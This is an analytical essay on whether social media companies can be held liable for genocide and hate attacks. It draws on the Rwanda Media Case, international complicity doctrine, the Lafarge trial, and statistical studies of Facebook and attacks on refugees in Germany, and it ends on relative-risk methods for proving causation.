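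The court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to restore their property or pay compensation, and to report on its progress within two years. The judgment is final (Human Rights Watch, *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026), but the court cannot enforce it (PBS News, *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide*, 2026). Myanmar's government has called the ruling unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026). Refugees who doubt that Myanmar will pay have a practical reason to keep pursuing Meta, which could easily afford to compensate them.

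## Rwanda's hate radio: how international tribunals tie media to killing

Unlike the International Court of Justice, criminal tribunals judge individuals. The tribunal for Rwanda closely examined how far the people behind a radio station and a newspaper shared responsibility for the genocide.

On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Over the next hundred days or so, soldiers, militiamen and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private station on air since July 1993, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and told listeners where to find particular people. An economist later estimated that the station accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence, but the judges had no such estimate.

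The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which the UN had created to prosecute those responsible for the genocide, tried three men together in the Media Case. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer, had helped to found RTLM. Barayagwiza was also a leader of the CDR, a Hutu extremist party whose youth wing took part in the killing. Hassan Ngeze had founded and edited *Kangura*, a newspaper that had published hatred of the Tutsi since 1990.

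In December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, incitement to genocide, conspiracy, extermination and persecution. In November 2007 the Appeals Chamber overturned some of these convictions, including all those for conspiracy. The ICTR's *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007) explains that the evidence was consistent with a common plan but did not exclude other reasonable explanations. The Chamber was equally strict about causation.

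### From a broadcast to a death

To prove that RTLM had instigated genocide, prosecutors had to show that its broadcasts contributed substantially to killings, but not that they were a but-for cause. The trial judges found broadly that the killing of Tutsi resulted at least partly from the station's message. The Appeals Chamber noted that they had linked specific killings to the broadcasts only where RTLM had named the victims or directed their movements, and it examined those deaths one by one.

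Four cases concerned broadcasts before 6 April, and the prosecution lost all of them. In one, the only evidence that a man's children had died came from an expert witness, who was apparently repeating what the father had told an investigator. In another, attackers burned a regional medical director alive a few days after RTLM denounced him, but the evidence was a short account in a book whose author never testified.

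The other two deaths were not in doubt. RTLM had named Charles Shamukiga repeatedly since December 1993, and soldiers of the Presidential Guard killed him on 7 April. It had named Daniel Kabaka from mid-March, and gendarmes killed him a few days after the genocide began. The judges still called the link between the broadcasts and the killings tenuous. They reasoned that the longer the gap between a broadcast and a killing, the more likely it is that something else was the real cause. Although many Rwandans listened to RTLM, nobody had shown that the killers had heard the broadcasts that named the victims.

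After 6 April the broadcasts became more practical. RTLM broadcast the licence number of the car in which Désiré Nsunguyinka was travelling, and men at a roadblock killed him, his wife, his sister and his brother-in-law. On 11 April it told Tutsi who had fled to go home, because a search for guns was about to start and the houses of anyone absent would be destroyed. Several people who went back died that day. The Appeals Chamber upheld the finding that such broadcasts had contributed substantially to the deaths.

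The appeal judges scrutinized that finding much less than the one about the earlier broadcasts. Nahimana did not appear to dispute it, and Barayagwiza denied any link without giving reasons, so the appeal judges only had to find that the trial judges had not been unreasonable. They cited no proof that the men at the roadblock had been listening. But a car's number plate is so specific, and so useful to killers during a genocide, that coincidence is hard to believe.

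The case against *Kangura* failed on causation. The tribunal could convict only for conduct in 1994, but the attacks that witnesses described as following *Kangura*'s articles took place in 1990 and 1991. The newspaper did not appear between 6 April and mid-July 1994. The Appeals Chamber thought *Kangura* was probably linked to the genocide because it had contributed to a climate of violence, but could not find beyond reasonable doubt that it had contributed substantially to the genocide. Most of the evidence about Facebook in Myanmar also concerns a climate of hatred, so a criminal court would probably find it inadequate for the same reason.

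### What remained of the convictions

Apart from conspiracy, the appeal left the three men in very different positions.

| Defendant | Media convictions that fell | Media convictions that stood | Other convictions that stood | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahimana | Genocide, extermination | Incitement and persecution, as a superior at RTLM | None | Life, cut to 30 years |
| Barayagwiza | Genocide, incitement, extermination and persecution, as a superior at RTLM | None | Genocide, extermination and persecution, through the CDR and its militia | 35 years, cut to 32 |
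| Ngeze | Genocide, persecution | Incitement, for articles from 1994 | Aiding and abetting genocide and extermination, at roadblocks | Life, cut to 35 years |

The convictions for genocide itself that survived appeal were based on roadblocks where militiamen picked out Tutsi who were then killed, not on what a radio station or newspaper had put out.

Nahimana escaped the genocide conviction even though RTLM's later broadcasts contributed to killings. He had founded the station, written some of its editorials, and told Radio Rwanda on 25 April 1994 that he was happy with RTLM's work in raising awareness. None of this proved that he took an active part in the broadcasts that led to deaths.

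His remaining convictions rest on superior responsibility, which makes a boss guilty if he has effective control over subordinates, knows or has reason to know of their crimes, and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The evidence of control included his response when RTLM was attacking the commander of the UN peacekeepers on air in the summer of 1994. The French ambassador complained to Nahimana, who promised to speak to the journalists. The attacks stopped within about two days, so he could evidently have tried to stop the calls for murder as well.

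Barayagwiza was the station's second most senior figure, but the judges were satisfied that he had effective control only until 6 April, before the broadcasts became criminal. In *The Consequences of Inaction*, Shah (2025) uses the Media Case to examine whether social media companies could be liable for the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. She reads the appeal as affirming that media executives must prevent the spread of violent content. That is correct for Nahimana, but Barayagwiza was also an executive, and the appeal judges reversed every conviction that depended on his role at RTLM.

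### Incitement and instigation

Direct and public incitement to genocide is complete as soon as somebody broadcasts or publishes the words, even if nobody acts on them. The states that drafted the Genocide Convention in 1948 wanted courts to be able to step in before a genocide began. Instigation means prompting another person to commit a crime. Unlike incitement, it requires that the crime take place and that the prompting contribute substantially to it. The instigator must also intend the crime or be aware of a substantial likelihood that it will follow.

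Prosecutors don't have to prove that incitement caused any violence, so the crime's other elements are narrow. The speaker must intend genocide, and the words must directly appeal for it, which excludes vague suggestion and ordinary hate speech. Judges may consider context, so a coded phrase can qualify if the audience understands it as a call to kill. Although RTLM's broadcasts between 1 January and 6 April 1994 spread hatred, the Appeals Chamber concluded that none of them directly called for genocide.

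Richard Ashby Wilson, a scholar of law and anthropology, argued in *Inciting Genocide with Words* (2015) that ICTR judges repeatedly looked for violent consequences in incitement cases, although the offence does not require any. The Appeals Chamber allowed judges to treat the genocide that followed as evidence of how listeners had understood the words. This is reasonable, but relying on such evidence too heavily creates the danger Wilson identified. Judges will see a call for genocide that nobody obeys as harmless, and the offence will no longer help prevent genocide.

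Neither offence fits social media executives. They do not write the posts, and there is no sign that any of them has wanted a group destroyed. Instigation fits slightly better, because ranking can show a call to violence to people who would otherwise have missed it, but choosing an algorithm's objective can hardly be described as prompting a stranger to kill. Prosecutors would more naturally turn to aiding and abetting.

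### An executive who has been warned

Suppose the head of a social media company learns from her local staff that a militia has carried out massacres in three districts, each time after kidnapping rumours went viral on the company's feed. Her engineers offer to stop the feed from promoting such rumours in that country. She refuses because engagement would fall, and the militia attacks a fourth district.

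Nahimana was convicted under superior responsibility for incitement committed by his subordinates, RTLM's journalists. That doctrine would not apply to the executive, because the militiamen and the people who wrote the rumours do not work for her, and her engineers have committed no crime for which she could be held responsible.

Aiding and abetting requires conduct that assists the crime, which the Appeals Chamber said can be an act or an omission. Nahimana's lawyers argued that an omission should count only if the criminal law imposed a duty to act, or if a superior's presence at the scene encouraged the killers. The judges did not need to settle the point. A prosecutor could avoid the question by charging the executive with continuing to run the ranking system, which is an act.

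The conduct must also have a **substantial effect** on the crime. A prosecutor in a platform case could have better evidence of this than the Rwanda tribunal had. A radio station has no list of its listeners, so nobody could show that Shamukiga's killers had heard his name. A platform's records may show that a particular militiaman's account displayed the rumour one evening, and investigators may be able to prove that he joined an attack at dawn. But the prosecutor would still have to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the militia's own plans, as in Myanmar.

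The executive must **know** that her conduct helps the crime. She need not know exactly which crime the militia will commit, but she must be aware of its essential elements. The tribunals have found it enough that a defendant was aware that one of several crimes would probably occur. Knowing of three massacres with the same sequence of events would come close to giving her that awareness. Most real warnings are weaker. When David Madden compared Facebook with Rwanda's radio in 2015, he described the danger well, but his listeners could not have known from his warning that the army would attack Rohingya villages two years later. General warnings are good evidence of negligence, but negligence is not enough for this kind of complicity.

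### Whether the help must be aimed at the crime

The definition in the Media Case also describes aiding and abetting as conduct "aimed specifically" at assisting a crime, a phrase that matters a great deal to a platform. Judges had repeated versions of it for years without giving it much weight, until lawyers began to argue that prosecutors had to prove "specific direction" as a separate element.

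In February 2013 the Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff. He had supplied the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and massacred Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica. The majority reasoned that this army was also fighting a war, which is not in itself a crime, and that the prosecution had not proved that Perišić directed his help at the atrocities rather than the war effort.

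Two appeal judgments soon rejected the ruling's requirement of specific direction. In September 2013 the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that customary international law did not require it, and upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, who had armed and advised rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014, in the case of the Serbian politician Nikola Šainović and others, a differently composed panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal's Appeals Chamber also rejected the requirement, though Perišić remained acquitted.

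If specific direction were required, the executive would almost certainly go free, because her system ranks recipes and rumours by the same formula. Under the *Taylor* and *Šainović* rulings, the formula's neutrality is no defence if she knows that it is substantially helping a militia to kill. The reasoning in these rulings is stronger, because the supplier of a general service often has no interest in what its customers do, and a rule that excused every indifferent supplier would excuse some who knew exactly what they were assisting. The knowledge test alone could criminalise a great deal of ordinary commerce in countries at war, which is the case for *Perišić*, but the requirement of a substantial effect already excludes most of it.

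### The International Criminal Court's stricter test

The tribunals for Rwanda, Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone dealt with particular conflicts. The permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) applies its own Rome Statute, which requires prosecutors to prove more. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who aids a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, so knowledge is not enough. The executive kept the ranking unchanged to maintain engagement, and she may have hoped that the militia would not attack. She is not guilty under this provision unless a court treats acceptance of a known consequence as a purpose, which would stretch the word.

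Article 25(3)(d) is more promising. It applies to anyone who contributes in any other way to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the contributor need not share the group's aim if she knows the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, of helping to arm fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro.

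The first part of the rule is met if the militia's members have agreed to attack civilians, because they then have a common purpose. A crowd that formed around a rumour might not have one. On the second part, the executive deliberately left the ranking alone, but her lawyers would say that she intended only to run a feed, never to contribute to a crime. The prosecutor would reply that she knew she was contributing and carried on. The third part, whether she knew what the militia intended, would probably decide the case, and the three earlier massacres would be the main evidence.

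The ICC's closest case about communications is discouraging for prosecutors. Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of a Rwandan rebel group in eastern Congo, issued press releases from France that allegedly helped the group by denying its crimes. In December 2011 a majority of the pre-trial judges refused to send him to trial, partly because they found that he had not contributed significantly to the crimes. Press releases issued after an attack are less likely to contribute to it than posts that precede it. But Mbarushimana belonged to the group and spoke for it, whereas a platform executive would be an outsider.

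The ICC could not try the company, because Article 25(1) of its statute gives it jurisdiction only over human beings. France proposed including companies when states negotiated the statute in Rome in 1998, but many legal systems did not then recognise corporate crime, and the negotiators dropped the idea. No principle of international law stops other courts from trying companies, and in 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt of court.

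The restriction matters because knowledge in a large company may be spread among many people. A moderator may know about the rumours, a regional manager about the massacres and an engineer about the ranking weights, while no single person knows enough to be an accomplice. Prosecuting an executive also does not make the company compensate anyone.

### Scholars on platform complicity

Legal scholars began to examine these possibilities soon after the UN mission reported on Myanmar. In *Move Fast and Break Societies*, Singh (2019) set out options for accountability under international criminal law when people use social media as a weapon. She was then a legal officer at the Lebanon tribunal and later advised Twitter on conflicts including those in Ethiopia and Ukraine, according to Just Security's *Shannon Raj Singh*.

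In *Platform-Enabled Crimes*, the law professor Rebecca Hamilton coined the term "platform-enabled crimes" for crimes that other people commit with the help of a platform's ordinary business activities. These activities look banal to the company's staff, who are only trying to sustain engagement. Hamilton treats Facebook as complicit in the Rohingya genocide, but she does not expect international criminal law to deal with such cases on its own. She recommends that survivors, prosecutors and legislators pursue several routes at the same time, including new domestic laws, regulation, and cooperation between international and national prosecutors on corporate cases.

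Her pluralism is easier to defend than a plan that relies on the ICC. Even Yue's *The Weaponization of Facebook in Myanmar*, which considers which international crimes might cover Facebook's conduct, acknowledges significant obstacles to liability and leaves aside the question of jurisdiction over companies. The theory may be sound, but a prosecutor would still have to establish jurisdiction.

In *Incitement on Trial* (2017), Wilson argues that international tribunals have struggled to convict people for inciting speech in large part because it is hard to prove that words caused violence. If judges find it hard to connect a speaker with a killing, they will find it harder to connect the killing with a company that ranked the speaker's words. Platform records might help prove who saw a post, but they cannot show why someone who saw it decided to kill.

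Others worry about freedom of expression. Judge Theodor Meron dissented from Nahimana's conviction for persecution because he thought hate speech that does not call for violence should not be an international crime. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a human rights organisation that made submissions on the appeal, warned that governments could use a vague definition of incitement to suppress their critics. The Appeals Chamber was unconvinced, but the danger to speech is greater when platforms are held responsible. An executive who fears prison may bury every angry post from a country in conflict, including posts in which members of a minority describe what soldiers are doing to them. A strict requirement of knowledge reduces this risk, which is a good reason not to replace it with negligence.

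### A company on trial in Paris

French prosecutors can charge companies with crimes, and they have charged the cement maker Lafarge, which kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. Other multinationals left in 2012, but Lafarge withdrew only its expatriate staff and kept its Syrian employees at work until Islamic State seized the site in September 2014. To keep the plant open, Lafarge paid nearly €5.6 million to armed groups and intermediaries through its Syrian subsidiary, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Le cimentier Lafarge reconnu coupable de financement du terrorisme en Syrie*.

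On 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court found Lafarge guilty of financing terrorism and violating sanctions, and fined it €1.125 million. Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* reports that the judges called the company's dealings with ISIS a "commercial partnership". The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. *War and business* reports that Christian Herrault, the deputy director responsible for Syria, received five years because, according to the court, he had led the negotiations with ISIS. Lafont's lawyer said he would appeal the verdict.

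Financing terrorism is a separate offence from complicity in atrocities because it does not require proof that the money contributed to any particular killing. The National (2026) reported after the verdict that French investigators were still examining whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity. No court has yet tried that charge.

In 2021 France's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, nevertheless restored the complicity charge after a lower court had dismissed it. It held that an accomplice must know that others are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity and must help them, but need not share their aim. Knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose could be enough, even if the company's motive was commercial. The court let the charge stand again in January 2024.

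This is much closer to the *Taylor* and *Šainović* rulings than to Article 25(3)(c). A company that wanted only to sell cement or advertising could be an accomplice. But the French ruling relies on two facts that a case against a platform might lack. Lafarge's managers negotiated with a particular armed group, while a ranking system serves millions of users whom nobody at the company has met. And the court could describe ISIS as exclusively criminal, which would be harder to say of a national army such as Myanmar's. A platform's position would be more like Lafarge's if its staff had identified a militia's accounts, knew the militia was killing civilians, and kept promoting its posts.

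The charge can also affect whether victims are compensated. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict*, the Paris court refused compensation to Lafarge's former Syrian employees because it held that individuals cannot be victims of terrorism financing. Crimes against humanity plainly do have individual victims. About 430 Americans of Yazidi descent, members of a religious minority that ISIS tried to destroy, have sued the company in the United States.

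French prosecutors could pursue Lafarge partly because it was a French company. Meta is American, and the United States has no federal statute on crimes against humanity, although it has one on genocide. Victims of attacks linked to social media have therefore relied mainly on civil suits, where they have to prove less about causation and intent but must find and pay for much of the evidence themselves.

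## Attacks on refugees in Germany: measuring how much violence a platform adds

A civil claimant has to show that the platform made a difference, and the most detailed attempt to measure this comes from Germany. About 890,000 asylum seekers arrived there in 2015, and over the next two years their opponents carried out thousands of attacks, mostly on refugees' homes. The attacks were far less deadly than those in Myanmar or Rwanda, but they were numerous and widespread enough for researchers to compare them across towns and from week to week.

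### Towns, weeks and a party's Facebook page

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019), the economists Müller and Schwarz used a list of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents from January 2015 to early 2017, which two German organisations had compiled from government statements, police reports and the press. The list contains 2,226 cases of property damage, 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations, 225 arsons and a few suspected cases. Müller and Schwarz grouped the incidents by week and municipality, covering 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks.

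They had no data on how much people in each town used Facebook, so they built substitute measures from the page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. They measured how heated the online mood was each week by counting posts on the page that contained the German word for refugee. They measured local exposure by dividing the number of people in each town who had interacted with the page by the town's population. They could find a place of residence for 39,632 of the page's 93,806 active users.

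In simplified form, their model is:

attacks per asylum seeker = β × (local AfD-page users per head × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect + controls

The town effect controls for whatever makes a town permanently more violent, and the week effect controls for news that raises attacks everywhere. β then measures how much more attacks rise in towns with many users of the page during weeks when the page fills with posts about refugees.

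Bochum and Hannover differ by about one standard deviation in AfD-page users per head. When the page goes from a quiet week to a heated one, with about 123 more posts about refugees, the model predicts a larger rise in attacks in the city with more users. The difference between the two cities' increases equals 35% of the average attack rate.

Towns with many AfD-page users may simply be more hostile to refugees, which could explain the extra rise in attacks. But towns with many AfD voters had no such rise once the model accounted for Facebook users, and posts on the page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The pattern held for arson, assault and property damage but not for incidents at demonstrations. These results weaken the alternative explanation but don't rule it out, since people who comment on a far-right page may be more hostile than people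 who only vote for the party.

### When Facebook went down

For a stronger test, Müller and Schwarz used outages, which cut people off from Facebook without changing how they feel about refugees. If Facebook spreads the mood that leads to attacks, then in weeks when anti-refugee feeling is high, there should be fewer attacks in places that are offline than in places that are online. If the attacks only cause the posts, an outage should reduce the posts but not the attacks.

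They identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a particular week. Attacks were about 70% lower in those cases, and the usual link between refugee posts and attacks disappeared. They also found eight weeks in which Facebook itself had major problems across Germany. Attacks were about 40% lower in those weeks, and towns with many AfD-page users no longer had an extra rise in attacks when the page had more posts about refugees.

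The internet result is based on very few attacks. An average municipality had about one attack every 149 weeks, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally contain about two. A 70% fall from two attacks is hard to distinguish from chance. Müller and Schwarz report similar results with a broader measure that covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, but at the average rate even those would contain only about eight attacks. They also randomly assigned 313 fake outages 500 times, and 97% of the fake sets gave a weaker result than the real one. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't confirm the size of the effect.

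The evidence from Facebook outages covers far more attacks, since Germany had about 30 a week, but only eight outages. The 40% figure compares the outage weeks with all others, so the drop could partly have another cause. Facebook outages also tend to last hours rather than days, so such a large fall over a whole week is surprising. A more careful comparison, between towns with many and few AfD-page users in the same week, gives a result in the same direction but is less precise. With the basic controls, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

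### The critics and the replies

The study became famous before any journal had accepted it. In August 2018, the New York Times reported that attacks rose by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average, and that this effect drove a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* collected the objections. The 50% figure came from an earlier draft, and the authors had since cut it to 35%. Dean Eckles, a statistician at MIT, complained that every robustness check happened to support the thesis and that the outage results had no robustness checks.

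Müller and Schwarz also estimated general Facebook use from the page of German Nutella fans, to check that their results did not depend on far-right users. Critics joked that the study might equally show that Nutella causes violence. Schwarz told Tidey (2018), in *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany*, that he would have used municipal data on Facebook use if any had existed, and that activity on the Nutella page was unrelated to far-right activity. His reply is reasonable, because a crude measure of Facebook use normally makes a real relationship look weaker, and it creates a false one only if Nutella fans differ from other people in some way that also predicts attacks.

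Some of the other criticisms are now weaker. The 2019 version includes checks on the outage analysis, one of which uses only incidents from official sources, because journalists might miss attacks when the internet is down. The peer-reviewed version, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* and kept the causal claim. The same economists found a similar pattern in the United States between Twitter use and hate crimes against Muslims. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, reran that analysis and confirmed its main result, a 32% rise in hate crimes for each standard deviation of Twitter use. Their rerun could catch calculation errors but not flaws in the original design.

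Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread hostility to refugees that had other sources, not that it created the hatred "out of thin air". Their evidence for this is fairly good, but their evidence for the percentage of violence that Facebook added is much weaker, and a claimant in court would need that percentage.

### The same dispute about Rwandan radio

Researchers had already argued over a similar estimate for RTLM, the station in the Media Case. Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so some villages could receive RTLM while similar villages nearby could not. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared these villages in *Propaganda and Conflict* and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence. Much of the effect occurred outside the station's range. He found that the broadcasts increased militia violence more by drawing in people from neighbouring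 villages than by influencing listeners directly.

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts strong claims about RTLM. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined who could hear the station, when it broadcast and what it said, and interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that the broadcasts were not a primary determinant of the genocide and had effects only in a wider context of violence. In his 2019 version, Straus accepts that RTLM instigated certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital. In an article on measures of media availability, FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, points to another objection. People in a village that can receive a station do not necessarily listen to it, and few researchers know enough about local habits to say whether they did.

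The two positions are closer than they look. If RTLM accounted for a tenth of the violence, other causes accounted for the rest, which is roughly what Straus argues. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that an estimate of the average effect cannot refute his claim that radio mattered only where violence was already under way. But a tenth of the violence still means an enormous number of victims, and a cause that historians consider secondary can be very important to a court deciding liability.

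### Having a platform and ranking its posts

During an outage, people cannot see any posts, ranked or unranked, message each other or organise in groups on Facebook. The German study therefore measures the effect of Facebook as a whole. A claimant who challenges the design of the ranking system needs to know how many attacks would have happened if Facebook had used a different feed, which an outage cannot show.

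Müller and Schwarz found that the link between exposure and attacks was stronger where the average AfD-page user received more likes and comments. That fits the idea that engagement spreads hatred, but the pattern would also appear if those users were angrier or had more friends.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), in full force from January 2018, threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly after notice. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller, 2022) found that the posts of AfD followers on Twitter became less toxic after the law, and that attacks on refugees fell more in towns with more AfD followers on Facebook. Crimes such as theft, which online hatred should not affect, did not fall in the same way. A later version of the study (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz,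 2024) put the reduction in attacks at 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right content. This suggests that a platform's policies can affect violence, though by much less than one might expect from the outage figures. Because the law concerned the removal of posts, the study does not show the effect of ranking.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Researchers can test ranking directly by giving some users a different feed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Defenders of the companies can fairly cite this result, but the experiment measured only what happens when people who have used a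 ranked feed for years switch to a chronological one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Those who switched from chronological to ranked moved towards conservative positions. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities. Those who switched from ranked to chronological did not move back, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after the switch. Neither switch significantly affected hostility towards the other party (affective polarization).

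A company in court cannot infer that its ranking system did no harm just because switching it off has no immediate effect. Earlier ranking shaped some of what a chronological feed contains, so comparing that feed with a ranked one misses part of the system's contribution.

Gauthier and colleagues also audited the feeds of several hundred participants, using a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each setting. They found that the ranking system promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* describes a separate experiment on X, in which researchers used an extension to reorder the ranked feed. Hostility between parties increased when they moved up posts that expressed partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes, and decreased when they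 moved such posts down. This kind of experiment is the most useful for a design claim because it compares two orderings of similar material and so comes closest to isolating the effect of the order.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) comes closest to measuring violence. In this field experiment with 9,386 adult social media users, most of whom joined in August and September 2024, researchers tested five alternative ranking systems, four of them designed to reduce polarization, and measured their effects on ten outcomes specified in advance. Three outcomes changed significantly: polarization, positive experiences and active time on the platform. Support for partisan violence, also among the ten, did not change significantly.

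None of these experiments measured attacks, and none could have. If a dangerous feed turned one user in 100,000 into an attacker, we would expect about 0.09 extra attackers among 9,386 participants, even if all of them had that feed. An effect far too small for an experiment to detect can still kill people when a company uses the feed across a whole country. The experiments make it plausible that ranking affects hostility, but the evidence linking hostility to violence still comes from studies such as the German one, which cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

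### From a statistic to one victim

If a court accepts that a platform increases attacks, it has accepted general causation. A family whose home burned down must still prove specific causation, meaning that the platform caused that particular fire. Courts have faced the same problem in cases about drugs and chemicals, and some have used a formula to address it.

Relative risk (RR) is the rate of attacks with exposure to the platform divided by the rate without it. If nothing else is known about a particular attack, the probability that it happened because of the platform is:

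probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The numerator is the extra risk and the denominator is the total risk. If 1,000 attacks would have happened anyway and the platform raises the total to 1,300, then RR is 1.3, and 300 of the 1,300 attacks are extra. Nobody can tell which ones, so the chance that any given victim's attack was one of the extra ones is 300 in 1,300, or about 23%.

| Relative risk | Attacks without the platform | Attacks with it | Extra attacks | Probability for each victim | More likely than not? |
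|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | No |
| 1.3 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 300 | 23% | No |
| 2.0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | No |
| 2.1 | 1,000 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 52% | Yes |

At a relative risk of 1.3, all 1,300 victims lose, and the platform pays nothing for the 300 attacks it added. At 2.0 it pays nothing for the 1,000 it added, because the probability that it caused any given attack is exactly 50% and the standard requires more. At 2.1 every victim wins in full, including the 1,000 who would have been attacked anyway. The usual standard of proof works tolerably well when errors fall at random on both sides, but here every claimant has the same statistical evidence, so all the errors favor the same side.

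American judges adopted this reasoning in suits over a swine flu vaccine that some recipients blamed for a nerve disorder. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, from a legal blog that leans towards defendants, quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), in which a federal court in California held that a relative risk above two met the claimant's burden of proof. Some courts have made this a minimum. Tortini notes that in *Young v. Memorial Hermann Hospital System* (2009), a federal appeals court read Texas law as requiring a doubled risk.

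In the German case, the probability of causation depends heavily on which estimate is used. The 35% figure would give a probability of about 26% if it were a relative risk of 1.35, but it compares more exposure with less, rather than Facebook with no Facebook. The outages come closer to that comparison. If attacks were 40% lower without Facebook, the probability was 40% and the victims would lose. A 70% reduction without the internet would raise the probability to 70%, enough for them to win, but that result rests on about two expected attacks, and an internet outage cuts off much more than Facebook. A judge would be right to be cautious about both estimates.

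A claim about ranking is even harder to support, because it requires comparing the actual rate of attacks with the rate under a lawful feed. That rate would probably be higher than the rate with no platform at all, which would make the relative risk lower. Nobody has estimated this relative risk.

Yanagizawa-Drott's 10% is yet another quantity, the station's share of all the violence in Rwanda, including places without reception. If half the violence had occurred within range of the station, and its effect had not spread further, the station would have accounted for 20% of the violence within range. The claimant needs the figure for people in her position, and a national average can be well below it.

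### What the formula leaves out

The formula is correct only if the relative risk reflects only Facebook's effect on violence. If it is partly due to hostile towns happening to use Facebook heavily, the calculated probability is too high. The other common failures make it too low.

The formula counts only the net increase in attacks, so it misses cases where the platform changed who was attacked. Suppose that 100 attacks would have happened anyway, and the platform adds 30. In 40 of the original 100, rumours on the platform also lead the attackers to burn one refugee home instead of another in the same town. The relative risk is 1.3, and the formula gives 23%. But 70 of the 130 attacks, or 54%, hit victims who would have been spared without the platform. If the platform also prevents some attacks, perhaps because potential attackers stay at home arguing online, the net increase understates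 the number it causes even further.

Timing raises a similar problem. According to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide that American judges use, a doubled risk no longer gives a reliable probability of causation if, for example, the exposure brings a disease on earlier. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) objects that researchers can calculate the risk within shorter periods after exposure. In reply to similar criticisms, Tortini insists that the claimant must prove any such complication. The objection has some merit, and the weekly German data are an example of using shorter periods. But it is unfair to demand finer data from a claimant if only the defendant has them.

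Spillovers also lower the estimate. If people repeat a Facebook rumour in a town where few use Facebook, attacks rise there too, and the town's attack rate is no longer what it would have been without the platform. Suppose the true rate without Facebook is 100 attacks, the rate in exposed towns is 130, and word of mouth raises the rate in the comparison towns to 110. The measured relative risk falls from 1.3 to about 1.18, and the probability from 23% to 15%. Yanagizawa-Drott's finding about neighbouring villages suggests this is a serious concern.

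Finally, the formula uses the but-for test, so it leaves out attacks like the one in the hypothetical village, where enough men would have come without the feed. A court that used the NESS or substantial factor test could still count the feed as a cause.

Better evidence about a particular attack can make the formula unnecessary. If records confirm that Facebook's ranking system showed posts about a refugee home to the man who then burned it, the probability of causation for that fire is far above the average. It is close to zero if he had no account and no friends with one. Such evidence is also the best answer to Wright and Puppe's objection that a bare statistic gives a judge no reason to believe anything about the particular case.

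### Paying for a share of the risk

Under proportional liability, a defendant pays each victim the full loss multiplied by the probability of causation. Suppose each of the 1,300 victims lost €10,000. The platform would pay each of them about €2,300, or €3 million in total, which equals the losses from the 300 extra attacks. It could no longer avoid paying by keeping its relative risk below two, and it would pay less if it made changes that reduced the violence.

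In *Barker v Corus* (2006), Britain's highest court similarly ruled that when several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and the worker developed a cancer, each employer should pay according to its share of the risk. Within months, Parliament made each employer liable for the full compensation for that cancer again, because workers were losing money when some of their former employers no longer existed. The case is easier than one about a platform because nobody doubted that asbestos had caused the disease, whereas most of the attacks in Germany would probably have happened without Facebook.

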